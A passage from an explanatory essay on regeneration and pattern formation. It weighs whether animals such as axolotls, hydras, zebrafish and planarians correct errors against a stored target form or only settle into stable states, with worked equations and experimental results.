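Limb experiments also show that a limb can grow when none is missing, and that a missing limb doesn't always regrow. When Otsuki and colleagues grafted little-finger skin onto a thumb-side wound with a nerve supply, an extra limb grew in three of six attempts, although the animal was not missing one. Skin with a disrupted *Hand2* gene produced none in six. If surgeons build an arm with two thumb sides or two little-finger sides and then amputate it, it does not regenerate. Axolotls with strong *Hand2* activity across the whole limb bud grew only a spike, or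 no limb at all. A missing arm is about as large an error as an arm can have, but it doesn't lead to regrowth unless unlike cells interact. A difference between cells isn't enough by itself either. *Dorsoventral-mediated Shh induction is required for axolotl limb regeneration* notes that an amputated limb without its nerves doesn't even form a blastema.

How much of an arm grows back depends on its cells' positional identity, which varies along the arm's length. *Limb blastema formation* describes an experiment in which researchers moved blastemas from an axolotl's wrist, elbow and upper arm to the boundary between blastema and stump on a hind limb. The transplanted blastemas ended up at the ankle, knee and thigh respectively. Retinoic acid, a small molecule related to vitamin A, gives blastema cells the positional identity of cells closer to the body. With enough of it, an axolotl with an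 amputated hand can grow a complete limb from the stump (Polvadore and Maden, 2021, *Retinoic Acid Receptors and the Control of Positional Information*).

If someone cuts the arm at level 8 on the ten-level scale and retinoic acid resets the blastema to level 1, the blastema makes levels 1 to 10. Together with the eight levels in the stump, that gives the arm eighteen. Unlike in the cockroach, no reversed section fills the jump from 8 back to 1. Salamander blastema cells normally form only parts farther from the body than their own level.

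Retinoic acid can also produce a mismatch around the limb. McCusker, Lehrberg and Gardiner (2014), in *Position‐specific induction of ectopic limbs in non‐regenerating blastemas on axolotl forelimbs*, applied it to small blastemas at different points around the arm. Complete extra limbs grew from the thumb side and the upper surface, but not from the little-finger side or the underside. McCusker and colleagues suggest that retinoic acid gives all these cells the positional identity of cells close to the body on the little-finger side and underside, so they differ most from their neighbours where the limbs grew.

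In 2025, a team led by the biologist James Monaghan found how axolotls control their own retinoic acid levels. The broadcaster KRDO quotes Monaghan as saying that a single enzyme breaks the acid down. When the team blocked this enzyme, CYP26B1, injured axolotls again grew too much of the limb. According to BPoD's *Right Foot Forward*, reducing the breakdown produced the wrong limb segments, while a complete block prevented regeneration.

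Defenders of the test-operate-exit loop can reasonably argue that retinoic acid makes the test give a false reading, so the cells respond as if the stump ended at the shoulder and complete a correct arm from there. On this description, the process looks more like a thermostat than a clock. But the false reading concerns the blastema's own position. If anything also compared the length of the whole arm with a target, the remaining stump should have revealed the error.

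None of this explains what ends growth in a normal arm. Otsuki and colleagues report that the cells stop making Shh as regeneration finishes, but don't identify what stops them. *Limb Patterning* lists how limb cells regrow only the missing structures, instead of a complete second limb, as an open question. The claim that cells stop when the limb is complete is therefore more a description of the result than an explanation of it.

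### Thymuses and spleens

Positional values determine where structures form, but an organ in the right place can still be the wrong size. In the early 1960s, the Australian blood-cell researcher Donald Metcalf transplanted several young thymuses into the same mouse. Each grew to about the size of a normal adult thymus. When he did the same with spleens, each stayed small, and together they reached roughly the mass of one normal spleen.

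Suppose a mouse's thymus and spleen each normally weigh 60 milligrams, and six grafts replace one of these organs. Six thymus grafts would weigh 60 milligrams each, or 360 in total, while six spleen grafts would weigh about 10 milligrams each, or 60 in total.

Metcalf's thymus grafts show no sign that anything in the mouse measures its total thymus tissue. Each graft grew to full size regardless of the others, leaving the mouse with far more thymus than it needed. Each might limit itself with a substance that builds up inside it, or it might go through a fixed amount of growth. Metcalf's result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but one could test them by grafting half a young thymus and seeing whether it reached full size.

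The spleens must share something, since each one's growth depended on how many others there were. One possibility is that they release a substance into the blood that slows their growth. If its concentration rises with the total mass of spleen, growth would stop at the same total however many grafts there are. This feedback would regulate total spleen mass, which is a property of the whole body rather than of any single graft. Of the cases so far, it would come closest to detecting an error in the whole, though the error would be in the amount of tissue, not in anatomy.

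But a spleen consists largely of cells that arrive in the blood, so several spleens could be dividing up a limited supply of those cells, as the extra eyes in planarians do. An experimenter could test this by increasing the supply. The total mass of spleen would rise and stay up if supply had been setting the limit, but would fall again if feedback had.

The liver can similarly regain its size without regaining its shape. After surgeons remove two thirds of a rat's liver, the remaining lobes enlarge until the liver is close to its original mass, but the missing lobes don't grow back. The body evidently doesn't use the liver's shape to determine when growth should stop.

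### Fins that grow too long

Zebrafish regrow amputated fins to their original length, but some mutants have fins that grow much too long. In 2014, Simon Perathoner, Matthew Harris and colleagues found that one such mutation makes a potassium channel overactive. Another long-finned strain makes a different potassium channel in the fins, where it is normally absent. Both channels can alter the voltage across a cell's membrane. These fish also regrow long fins after an amputation, which would fit with voltage storing a target length that the mutations changed, but does not prove that it does.

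Scott Stewart, Kryn Stankunas and colleagues have proposed a model in which a regenerating fin stops growing without needing a target. In this model, cells inside each bony ray move to the tip after a cut and release signals that make the fin grow. These cells gradually turn back into ordinary tissue, and growth ends when too few are left. A thicker ray supplies more of the signalling cells, and rays taper from the base of the fin to its edge, so more grows back after a cut near the base than after one near the edge.

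A simplified version shows how this could restore the right length. Let P₀ be the number of growth-promoting cells at the start. If each adds a length g per day and a fraction δ of them leaves the pool each day, the total regrowth is

g P₀ / δ

If 100 cells each produce 1 micrometre of growth per day, and 10 per cent of the remaining cells are lost daily, the fin grows 1,000 micrometres. A cut nearer the edge, where the ray is thinner and supplies only 50 cells, leads to 500 micrometres of growth. If the ray tapers so that the number of cells is proportional to the length removed, the fin grows back to its original edge wherever it is cut. If a mutation slows the loss to 5 per cent per day, the first cut leads to 2,000 micrometres of growth, and so does every later cut at the same place, because the mutation persists. In this model the mutation only makes the same programme run for longer,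 even though a fin that returns to its new length after each injury looks as if it has a new target.

The model could also explain why growth is faster the more tissue an amputation removes, which is one of the more persuasive signs of error correction. *The relationship between growth and pattern formation* reproduces measurements by Iten and Bryant that show this pattern, with regeneration taking about the same time however much is removed. A tissue that measured what was missing would behave this way. If it replaced 10 per cent of the remaining shortfall each day, a fin that was 1,000 micrometres short would start growing at 100 micrometres a day and slow down as the gap closed. But 100 growth-promoting cells that each added 1 micrometre a day would produce the same growth curve if 10 per cent of them disappeared each day, so nobody could tell the mechanisms apart by watching a fin regrow.

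An experimenter could test whether a fin follows the programme or measures its shortfall by destroying half of the growth-promoting cells when the fin had regrown 500 micrometres. Under the programme, the fin would grow only 250 micrometres more and stop at 750, whereas a fin that measured its shortfall would still reach 1,000.

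## Can separated cells rebuild an animal?

Half a frog embryo, a planarian fragment and the stump of a fin keep part of the body's layout, which can guide new growth. Cells that have been separated and mixed have lost most of that layout, so if they still build the animal, they must create a new one or retain something of the old one.

In 1907, the American zoologist Henry Wilson squeezed pieces of a red sponge, *Microciona*, through fine silk cloth into sea water. The cloth broke the sponge into single cells and small clumps. The cells crept along the bottom of the dish, stuck to others they met and gathered into balls. Over the following days, the balls developed the canals and pumping chambers of a working sponge.

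Wilson had already seen sponge cells gather without being pressed through cloth. He reports in *Development of Sponges from Dissociated Tissue Cells* that when parts of a sponge die in an aquarium, the surviving cells can collect into masses. Gathering may therefore be part of how sponges survive bad conditions, and not only a response to an experimenter. Wilson thought the cells in these masses fused into one lump of protoplasm with many nuclei, but more recent work describes a loose mixture of separate cells.

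*Whole-Body Regeneration in Sponges* describes how the mixture becomes a primmorph, a ball of cells with a skin. Cells at the surface flatten and turn into skin cells. Some were wandering cells, and others were choanocytes, which pump water with a whip-like flagellum inside a collar and absorb both before they become skin. Because several other types of cell can become skin if they are at the surface, the old skin cells don't have to find their way back there.

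The cells of some sponge species don't develop beyond a ball. In 2016, Andrey Lavrov and Igor Kosevich compared three species, and only *Halisarca dujardinii* rebuilt a working sponge. *Halichondria panicea* stopped as a primmorph and *Haliclona aquaeductus* slightly earlier, probably because most of the cells inside their aggregates didn't move. But some of the failures may be due to how researchers kept the cells. *Divergent dynamics in whole-body regeneration and larval development of sponge Haliclona simulans* reports fully functional sponges from a close relative of *H. aquaeductus*, and describes a method that also works for three other types of sponge.

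Even in *Halisarca*, where the stages follow a fixed order, aggregates in a single dish develop at different speeds and range from a fraction of a millimetre to several millimetres across, according to *Expression of Wnt and TGF-Beta Pathway Components during Whole-Body Regeneration*. Sponges have no standard size or outline, so it is hard to say how close any aggregate came to the right one.

### A hydra from a pellet of cells

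Hydra is a better test because its anatomy is simple but definite. It is a freshwater polyp a few millimetres long, shaped like a tube with a foot at one end and a head at the other. The head has a mouth on a small cone, called the hypostome, and a ring of tentacles around the cone. The wall of the tube has two layers of cells, an outer ectoderm and an inner endoderm.

Noda reported in 1971 that aggregates of hydra cells could regenerate, and Gierer, Berking and colleagues (1972) confirmed this in another species in *Regeneration of Hydra from Reaggregated Cells*. They sucked hydras in and out of a narrow pipette until the tissue fell apart, let the larger pieces sink, and spun the remaining cells into a pellet. Within six hours the pellet had a smooth surface, and a clear outer layer was forming around an orange core. After 20 to 30 hours it was a hollow sphere. Irregularly scattered tentacle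 buds appeared on the second day and hypostomes on the third. The tentacles then collected around the hypostomes or disappeared, and by the fifth or sixth day the aggregate could eat brine shrimp.

An adult hydra has about 100,000 cells. All aggregates of 50,000 to 300,000 cells regenerated, but only 10 to 50 per cent of those with 20,000 did, and smaller ones became hollow spheres and developed no further. Aggregates of more than ten million cells also regenerated poorly, unless they were long and thin. About two thirds of the cells died or dropped out in the first two days, so the survivors rebuilt the animal while the group was shrinking. New nerve cells arose from a type of stem cell and replaced those that were lost.

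An aggregate often produced more than one hydra. Aggregates of cells from the middle of the body grew one, two or three poles, and larger aggregates typically grow more heads than small ones. Gierer and colleagues observed that the hypostomes eventually divide up the tissue, leaving several normal animals. *Linkage of several pattern forming reactions to generate complex structures*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biology, shows an aggregate with two heads and a single foot that later separated into two viable polyps.

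### What the cells remember

Separated cells keep some trace of where they came from. Gierer and colleagues made separate aggregates from the upper and lower halves of the hydra's trunk and stacked three of them in a tube. With upper cells at both ends and lower cells between, heads always formed at the ends. With the order reversed, heads always formed in the middle, though 9 of 20 stacks also grew a stray tentacle at an end. Pipetting had scrambled the direction each cell faced, so the trace must lie in how much of something the cells contain, or in the mix of cell types, rather than in a built-in top and bottom.

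When the cells are thoroughly mixed, this memory doesn't determine the new body's layout. *Studying evolution of the primary body axis in vivo and in vitro* describes labelling experiments in which hydra cells sorted only into ectoderm and endoderm, and the pattern along the body formed from scratch. So former head cells do not gather to make the new head.

A new head begins with a small group of cells that organises neighbouring cells. Ethel Browne discovered such a group in 1909, fifteen years before Spemann and Mangold published their newt experiment. *An evolutionarily-conserved Wnt3/β-catenin/Sp5 feedback loop restricts head organizer activity in Hydra* describes how Browne grafted a piece of colourless head onto the trunk of a coloured hydra, where a second body axis grew, mostly from the host's coloured cells.

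In 2000, Ulrich Technau and colleagues used aggregates of hydra cells to measure how large a group of cells must be to start a head. They cut off hydras' heads, took cells from the tips that had begun to regenerate, labelled them, and mixed them with ordinary trunk cells. Meinhardt (2012), in *Modeling pattern formation in hydra*, reports that the labelled cells were more likely than others to start a head only if 5 to 15 of them lay together. Two clusters could each make a head if they were at least 0.8 to 0.9 millimetres apart. At shorter distances, one cluster, usually the larger, suppressed the other.

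### An activator and a faster inhibitor

Long before these measurements, Gierer and Meinhardt (1972), in *A Theory of Biological Pattern Formation*, had proposed how a nearly uniform tissue could produce a head. In one version of their model, two substances change according to

∂a/∂t = ρ₀ρ + cρa²/h − μa + Dₐ ∂²a/∂x²

∂h/∂t = c′ρ′a² − νh + D_h ∂²h/∂x²

Here a is the concentration of an activator and h that of an inhibitor, at position x and time t. The source densities ρ and ρ′ are the tissue's capacity to make each substance at that position, and they change slowly if at all. The constant ρ₀ sets a small basal production of activator, and c and c′ set the strength of the reactions. The two substances break down at rates μ and ν and spread at rates Dₐ and D_h. The activator boosts production of both substances, while the inhibitor restrains the activator. Cells form a head where the activator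 level is high.

The pattern depends on the inhibitor spreading faster than the activator. If basal production is left out and ρ, ρ′, c, c′, μ and ν are all set to 1, a uniform tissue rests at a = 1 and h = 1. Chance might then raise a to 1.1 in a few cells. If the inhibitor stayed in those cells and adjusted quickly, h would rise to 1.21. The cells would make 1 unit of activator while losing 1.1, and the excess would fade. But if the inhibitor spreads through the whole tissue, h stays close to 1. The cells then make 1.21 units and lose 1.1, so the excess grows. Cells that started at 0.9 make 0.81 and lose 0.9, so their activator level falls further.

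The peak stops growing because it fills the tissue with inhibitor. Suppose one tenth of the tissue holds nearly all the activator and the inhibitor is spread evenly. Then h is a²/10, and production matches loss when a and h both reach 10. A cell elsewhere with a = 1 now makes 0.1 units and loses 1, so it can't start another head. Cutting off the head removes the source of the inhibitor. The leftover inhibitor breaks down, and the activator can rise again.

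In a large tissue the inhibitor breaks down before it reaches the far side. It typically travels a distance of √(D_h/ν). For hydra, Gierer and Meinhardt divided about 4 millimetres of the body into 40 segments and used D_h = 0.45 and ν = 0.0045, which gives 10 segments, or 1 millimetre. They chose the constants to fit grafting experiments, so the similar distance that Technau and colleagues later measured in aggregates is some evidence for the model.

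Suppose two heads must be at least 0.85 millimetres apart. On a ball 0.4 millimetres across, no two points are more than 0.63 millimetres apart along the surface, so only one head fits. On a ball twice as wide, the greatest distance is 1.26 millimetres, and a second head can form. In this form of the model, the number of heads follows from the size of the tissue, and nothing pushes an aggregate with three heads back towards one. (Versions of the model that scale with body size are a separate matter.)

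An aggregate of hydra cells with several heads can still split into normal animals. But the splitting may be ordinary reproduction rather than the repair of a mistake, because hydras usually reproduce by growing a bud with its own head, which then detaches.

Biologists have had trouble finding the two substances. Wnt3 and other Wnt proteins fit the role of activator reasonably well, but Mercker, Kazarnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mutual inhibition model of pattern formation* that nobody has identified a suitable inhibitor. In the model, the inhibitor must be most abundant in the head. Dickkopf proteins, which are known to block Wnt, are absent there, and another candidate, Sp5, doesn't spread between cells. Mercker and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers removed the head by tightening a hair around the body, which leaves no open wound. The animals regenerated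 poorly, although in the 1972 model any small fluctuation should have been enough to start a new head.

Their alternative uses the Dickkopf proteins that hydras actually have. Within a cell, one of these proteins and Wnt activity suppress each other, so when Wnt activity rises, it weakens its inhibitor and rises further. Wnt that spreads to other cells switches on a second Dickkopf protein, which suppresses Wnt activity farther away. In simulations, small aggregates grow one axis and large ones grow several heads, as in the 1972 model. The molecules involved may well turn out to be different again, but in both models a head arises from short-range activation and long-range inhibition, and no cell has to measure the whole animal.

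### Layers that form like oil and water

Before any head appears, the mixed cells have to form two layers, and physics may explain most of that step. In 1955, Philip Townes and Johannes Holtfreter separated the cells of amphibian embryos and mixed different types together. When they mixed future skin cells with cells from future nervous tissue, the nervous tissue ended up inside and the skin outside, roughly as in the animal.

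Malcolm Steinberg explained this in the 1960s by differences in adhesion. An exposed surface costs energy because the cells there have fewer neighbours to stick to. If γ_A and γ_B are the costs per unit area of exposing tissues A and B, and γ_AB is the cost of the boundary between them, then A sinks into B when

γ_A > γ_B + γ_AB

Two balls of tissue, A and B, each of radius 1, with γ_A = 10, γ_B = 4 and γ_AB = 3, have a total energy of 176 units when they are apart. The total falls to 117 if B wraps around A, but rises to 237 if A wraps around B. Cells that move around and tend to swap weak contacts for stronger ones will therefore end up with A in the middle. Steinberg also placed two intact lumps of tissue side by side instead of mixing their cells. One lump spread over the other, producing the same final arrangement as the mixed cells.

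Hydra cells seem to sort in a similar way. *Hydroidfest 2016* describes time-lapse films by Olivier Cochet-Escartin in which the two layers separated much like the two liquids in an emulsion. The films favoured surface tension over active rearrangement by the cells as the explanation for the sorting.

Steinberg's tissues are a clear case of equifinality, which means reaching the same end state from different starting states or by different routes. The cells formed the same layered arrangement whether they started as a random mixture or as two separate lumps, and an experimenter could predict that arrangement beforehand. Oil and water also settle into predictable layers, whether they start mixed or separate, so equifinality alone can't show that a system has a goal.

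Genes probably set how sticky each cell is, with values that evolution has tuned to produce a useful arrangement. That would give sorting a function in the historical sense, but it wouldn't mean that the cells compare their arrangement with a target. In 1994, Steinberg and Masatoshi Takeichi mixed cells that differed only in how much of one adhesion protein they made, and the cells with more of it went to the centre. Changing the adhesion changes the final arrangement by changing what drives the cells there, as reshaping the bowl would for the marble. It doesn't reset a separate target, as turning a thermostat's dial does.

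Adhesion also gives the aggregate only an inside and an outside. A sphere with two perfect layers still has no head or foot.

### Muscle fibres and stretching

The cells of a hydra's outer layer contain muscle fibres that run from head to foot. A piece cut from a hydra keeps this alignment, which makes it hard to tell whether the fibres help position the new head or only follow it. Aggregates of separated cells are more informative because separating the cells destroys the fibres.

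In *Anisotropic stretch biases the self-organization of actin fibers in multicellular Hydra aggregates*, Bailles, Serafini and colleagues (2025) tracked how the fibres became aligned again. They scored the alignment of neighbouring fibres with the average of cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between them, so 1 means perfectly parallel and 0 means no order. The score rose from 0.47 at 16 hours to 0.77 at 115 hours. Patches of aligned fibres formed first, then grew and merged. A chemical gradient acting alone over the whole sphere should have aligned the fibres more evenly, so they think neighbouring cells align with one another.

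They then tried to steer the process by putting aggregates in a gel with one small hole. The aggregates swelled with fluid, as they naturally do, and bulged out through the hole. Fibres lined up along the stretched tissue, typically within about five hours. The tip of the bulge had no *Wnt3* organiser, so a new head was not causing the alignment. The effect near the centre of the aggregate faded over the next few days. Changing the aggregate's shape had less effect. In sausage-shaped aggregates, the head organisers tended to lie near the ends, but the number of heads still depended on size.

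Geometry explains part of the final pattern. Fibres on a sphere can't run parallel everywhere, just as the hair on a ball can't be combed flat all over. At some points, called defects, the directions conflict. Each defect has a number, which counts how many turns the fibres make around it, and on a sphere these numbers must add up to 2. According to *Morphogenesis driven by nematic defects in active biological networks* (2026), a hydra has a +1 defect at the mouth and another at the foot. Each tentacle adds a +1 at its tip and two of −½ at its base, which cancel out. A hydra with two heads and one foot has three +1 defects, so geometry requires a −1 somewhere else, without any cell having to arrange it.

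The total does not determine where the defects are. Bailles and colleagues ran a thread through some aggregates, leaving two permanent holes in each, but these aggregates were not limited to two heads or two defects. The model in *Morphogenesis driven by nematic defects* treats defects as centres that drive growth, but Bailles and colleagues cite work in which a grafted piece of head changed the direction of the fibres. *Mechanics of axis formation in Hydra* (2026) concludes that the causal relation between the fibres and Wnt is still unknown.

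### Embryos that come apart on their own

Hydras do not normally fall apart into single cells, so evolution can hardly have selected them for recovering from it. Bailles and colleagues suggest that an aggregate happens to resemble a stage of normal development. A hatching hydra embryo also swells out through a hole in its eggshell, and in the one specimen they caught hatching, the fibres lay along the bulge. If they are right, the cells are following a normal developmental process from an unusual starting point.

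Annual killifish are small fish whose early embryonic cells separate, spread over the yolk and wander at random before they form any part of a body. *A computational framework for testing hypotheses of the minimal mechanical requirements* describes the cells as undifferentiated until they gather at one pole of the egg, where the embryo then takes shape. How they gather is unclear, but in the species studied in *Cell cycle dynamics during diapause entry and exit in an annual killifish*, they switch from erratic to directed movement and form a compact disc in about 15 hours.

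In the 1970s, John Wourms suggested that the scattered cells are interchangeable, so that survivors can replace any that die. *Gene expression patterns that support novel developmental stress buffering in embryos* reports some support for this. Embryos irradiated with ultraviolet light while their cells were scattered were delayed but could still develop normally. The same doses often caused abnormalities in embryos irradiated at a later stage. The embryos' recovery is a better candidate for an evolved ability than the hydra's. But it may not require any correction, because if no cell has a particular role yet, losing some leaves no particular role to fill.

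### Reaggregation and the five tests

Hydra aggregates start from greater disorder than any planarian fragment and still produce hydras, so they are very good at reaching the same end from different starting points. They need enough cells, and Gierer and colleagues found that more than 15 per cent of these must be epithelial, the type that forms the animal's two layers. The experimenter must also describe the end state carefully, which for most large aggregates is "heads about a millimetre apart" rather than "one normal polyp", at least for the first week or so.

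The order of events varies. Aggregates of trunk cells make hypostomes before tentacles, while aggregates of head cells make tentacles on the second day and hypostomes only on the fifth or sixth. This looks like reaching the same end by different means, but nobody had blocked one route to see whether the cells would take another. When researchers removed something essential, the cells often failed to rebuild the animal. In the sea anemone *Nematostella*, separated cells from the half of the embryo that contains the organiser can rebuild a polyp. Cells from the other half can do so only if researchers first supply the missing signal.

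Hydras respond to a limited kind of error, a shortage of inhibitor, and correcting it usually makes the anatomy right. Losing a head removes the inhibitor, and the response stops when a new head restores it. According to Meinhardt, if someone grafts a second head onto the lower end of a hydra's trunk and cuts off the original at least six hours later, the original often fails to grow back. Inhibitor from the graft reaches the upper end, which therefore behaves like the thermostat with a lamp beside it.

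The same graft shows that hydras have a target, at least for which end grows the head, that an experimenter can change without changing the machinery for making heads. A piece cut from the grafted animal after one day still grows its head at the original upper end. A piece cut after more than two days grows its head at the other end, and the reversal is permanent. The only difference is that the slowly changing source density has shifted. As with the planarian's eyes and the salamander's arm, the stored information concerns position and need not describe a whole hydra.

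The goal is hard to assign to anything but the group. Bailles and colleagues made their aggregates from batches of 50 hydras, so the new animal was not restoring any one of its donors. Starting a head takes a cluster of cells, and the spacing between heads is not a property of any single cell. But a group can have such properties without having a goal. The Max Planck Institute for Biology's *Primary pattern formation, organizing regions and regeneration* points out that sand dunes form on the same principle, as each dune builds itself up while wind keeps redistributing the sand.

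## Do cells store a target form, or only settle into it?

Levin claims that planarians store more than the positional information found in hydras and salamanders. On this view, regenerating tissue works towards a stored anatomy, which experimenters can rewrite without changing the worm's genes. Alternatively, tissue may settle into its usual form without a prior record of it.

The best-known picture of the alternative, that cells only settle into a form, was published by the British biologist Conrad Waddington in 1957. A ball, standing for a group of cells, rolls down a hillside with branching valleys, each leading to a different tissue or organ. If something knocks the ball partway up the side of a valley, it rolls back and continues down. The end of a valley is an attractor, a state toward which a system moves from a range of starting states. In Waddington's drawing, genes shape the hillside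 by pulling on it from below, like pegs and ropes under a tent. The genes affect every slope, but no part of the hillside is a plan of the adult.

If cells store a target, some physical state in the tissue represents the finished anatomy, and the cells compare the present anatomy with it. Bessonov and colleagues distinguish two possibilities by the information a regenerating animal uses. The animal may use only the information available at each moment, in which case amputation disturbs a stable pattern and the disturbance dies away. Or it may also use information about its former state and reduce the difference between that state and its present one.

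### Two explanations, one equation

Suppose that a tissue stores a target width for the head, r, and that the actual width, x, changes in proportion to its distance from r:

dx/dt = −k(x − r)

Let r be 10 units and k be 0.69 per day, which halves the gap every day. A head that starts at 4 grows to 7 after one day, 8.5 after two and 9.25 after three. A head that starts at 16 shrinks to 13, 11.5 and 10.75.

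Now remove the stored target, and imagine a landscape whose height at x is

V(x) = k(x − r)²/2

The slope at x is k(x − r), so the first equation also describes something that moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope. A marble in a bowl of this shape, filled with syrup thick enough to prevent overshooting, would pass through 7, 8.5 and 9.25 on the same days. So watching a head regrow, however precisely, can't show whether the tissue compares itself with a stored 10 or just moves downhill to a lowest point at 10.

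The number of cells in a planarian's eye, N, follows the equation dN/dt = s − dN, where s is the number of cells added each day and d is the fraction lost each day. N settles at 100 only because that is the ratio s/d. But the same equation can be written as dN/dt = −d(N − s/d), which looks like a controller with a target of 100 cells.

This difference can be tested. If r is a stored target, an experimenter should be able to find and change it without altering the rest of the machinery. Setting r to 12 would give a head 12 units wide, with the gap still halving every day. With r still at 10, changing k would affect how quickly the head reaches 10 units, but not its final width. In the eye, by contrast, doubling the rate of loss would make the eye settle faster and also halve its final size, because that rate helps determine both.

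### How a brief push can have a permanent effect

Much of the case for stored targets rests on changes that last long after their cause has gone. But an attractor can also explain a lasting change, if there are two of them. Take

dx/dt = x − x³

and let x describe the rear wound of a planarian fragment, with −1 for a tail and 1 for a head. Nothing changes if x is exactly −1, 0 or 1. But 0 is the top of a ridge, and x moves away from it on either side, towards −1 or 1.

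Suppose x starts at −1 and a push of strength 1 is added, so that dx/dt = x − x³ + 1. If the push lasts for one unit of time, x climbs to about −0.3, still short of the ridge, and slides back to −1 afterwards. If it lasts for two units, x reaches about 0.8 and then continues to 1 without the push. In this model, a brief treatment can permanently change a tail into a head, even though the equation contains no description of either.

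You could call this a memory, since x now depends on a past event. Like the position of a light switch, though, it records only a choice between two states that the wiring already allowed. Someone can set a thermostat to 18, 19.5 or 23 °C, whereas x will end at −1 or 1 after any push (unless the push leaves it balanced on the ridge).

### Worms that remain two-headed

Nogi and Levin (2005) proposed that cells at a planarian's wound receive signals through gap junctions indicating what remains at the other end of the fragment. If a tail is still there, for example, the signals would allow the cells to make a head.

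In 2010, Néstor Oviedo, Levin and colleagues reported that a short treatment with the gap junction blocker octanol could produce a lasting second head. Treated pieces cut from just in front of the tail all grew two heads. When the researchers later cut these worms in plain water, the worms grew two heads again. Silencing the genes for three gap junction proteins also produced two-headed worms, so the effect is probably not specific to octanol.

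Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, followed this up with trunk fragments from a clonal strain of *Dugesia japonica*. They kept the fragments in octanol for the first three days after the cut, then moved them to water and examined them at three weeks. Octanol washes out of the worms within a day.

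| Worms | Later treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 593 normal trunk fragments | Octanol | 25% had two heads, 72% looked normal, about 3% had no eyes and no clear shape |
| 100 two-headed worms | Recut in water | All had two heads |
| 155 treated worms that looked normal | Recut in water | 23% had two heads |
| 439 treated worms that looked normal | Recut in octanol | 24.5% had two heads |
| 102 two-headed worms | Recut, with a drug that makes cells more negative inside | 34% had one head |
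| 100 treated worms that looked normal | Recut, with the same drug | 1% had two heads |

The two-headed worms kept regrowing both heads over several months, until they were too small to cut.

The worms that looked normal are more surprising. When Durant and colleagues recut them as much as eight weeks later, nearly a quarter grew two heads, although the team had at first assumed that the octanol hadn't affected them. The proportion stayed about the same in later rounds. If only some of the worms had been altered, it would have fallen as those worms grew two heads and left the group. Each worm therefore seems to have the same chance of growing two heads when it is cut. At 25 per cent per round, about 42 out of 100 would still have one head after three rounds. Two neighbouring pieces of the same worm could also grow different numbers of heads, so the outcome isn't fixed in the parent before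 the cut.

Durant and colleagues then looked for what distinguished these worms from untreated ones. Brain tissue was only in the head, and an early head gene called *ndk* was active only there. A tail gene was as active in the tail as usual, and the dividing neoblasts were in their usual places. But a dye showed a difference in voltage. In a normal worm, cells are less negative inside at the head than at the tail. In the treated worms that went on to grow two heads, cells at the tail were less negative too, like those at a head.

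This is good evidence that something persists in a worm with normal anatomy, but weaker evidence that it is voltage. The dye shows only the outermost layers of cells. The comparison was also between untreated worms and treated worms that later grew two heads, so it doesn't show that tail voltage distinguishes treated worms that grow two heads from those that grow only one.

To test whether voltage has an effect, Durant and colleagues used SCH-28080, a drug that blocks an ion pump and makes planarian cells more negative inside. A third of the two-headed worms went back to one head, and those worms still grew one head after at least four more cuts without the drug. Voltage, or something the drug changes along with it, can evidently change the outcome permanently. But the worms received the drug while they were regenerating, and SCH-28080 suppresses heads in general. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*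 describes trunk fragments that grew no head in the drug. The drug may have switched one wound from growing a head to growing a tail, without correcting any stored target form.

### Heads that resemble other species

Octanol can also change the shape of a single head. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues treated more than 243 fragments of *Girardia dorotocephala*, a planarian with a pointed head and two long flaps beside its eyes. After three days in octanol and a week in water, some fragments had normal heads. Others had rounded heads like those of *Schmidtea mediterranea*, triangular heads like those of *D. japonica*, or thick-necked heads with flaps shaped like a cat's ears, like those of *Polycelis felina*. These species separated from *G. dorotocephala* at least 100 million years ago.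 The brains and the distribution of neoblasts changed too.

The heads varied in how closely they resembled those of other species. Emmons-Bell and colleagues marked corresponding points on each head, adjusted for size and rotation, and calculated an average distance between shapes, where 0 would be a perfect match. The cat-eared heads were 0.09 from real *P. felina* heads and 0.40 from normal *G. dorotocephala* heads. The triangular heads were 0.14 from *D. japonica* and 0.19 from normal. The rounded heads, which supposedly matched *S. mediterranea*, were 0.22 from that species, 0.25 from normal, and 0.17 from *D. japonica*. The researchers had also sorted the heads by appearance before measuring them, which makes some resemblance within each group almost inevitable. For the rounded heads, "rounder than usual" may be a better description than "the head of another species".

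The worms also lost the new shapes, remodelling their heads back to normal within 30 days without another injury. Levin describes the treated tissue as having moved to attractors that other species normally use. A true attractor would have kept the worms there, so these shapes are more like x at −0.3, partway up the slope and about to slide back.

Even after the worm had finished regenerating and had a working head, the head kept changing until it had the usual shape. The cells may have been correcting the head to match a stored shape. But planarians constantly replace their cells, so if octanol had disturbed only the building of the first head, new cells following undisturbed signals would gradually replace it with a normal one.

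### Rewritten memory or altered polarity?

Levin thinks a circuit of voltages stores the number of heads a worm should have, normally one, and that octanol can change this number to two. He calls the voltage pattern "quite literally the memory of the collective intelligence of the body" because it is stable, an experimenter can rewrite it, and it can stay unused until an injury. A treated worm can have one head while its pattern is set to two, so the pattern can't be a record of its current anatomy. Levin compares the pattern to counterfactual thought because it concerns what the worm would build if someone cut it.

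Levin also gives an example from deer. A wound to an antler can cause an extra branch to grow at the same place in later years, after the deer has shed the wounded antler and grown new ones. Cells in the scalp, where antlers start to grow, apparently keep some trace of where the wound was. This trace is less like a light switch than the worms' memory is, because it preserves a location and not only a choice between two ends. But it need not be a plan of the whole antler, since a lasting change in one part of the growing region might be enough to produce one extra branch.

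A simpler explanation for the two-headed worms is that the trunk keeps an altered polarity. Polarity is the property that makes one end of a piece behave as its front. In a worm with a head at each end, the tissue on either side of the middle presumably faces the nearer head, so a piece that includes the middle has a front at each end and grows a head at both. The new heads keep the tissue facing outward, so the next cut has the same result, without any part of the worm having to store how many heads to grow.

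Several facts favour the view that cells only settle into a form. Worms can become two-headed in many ways, including when researchers silence β-catenin. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* mentions an untreated culture in which four two-headed worms arose spontaneously. We would expect this if two heads were a state the worm could already fall into. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* also describes fragments from behind the pharynx that grew four heads when researchers combined octanol with partial removal of the nerve cords. Levin could say that this treatment set the number of heads to four, but it seems more likely that removing nerves created extra places where the tissue had no instruction to make something else.

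The same review reports that an electric current through a trunk fragment, with the positive electrode at the head wound, produces two heads if it is weak and a worm with its head and tail swapped if it is strong. The swapped worm still has only one head, so its head count is unchanged. A reversal of the fragment's head-to-tail polarity would explain both results, if the strong current reverses more of the fragment than the weak one.

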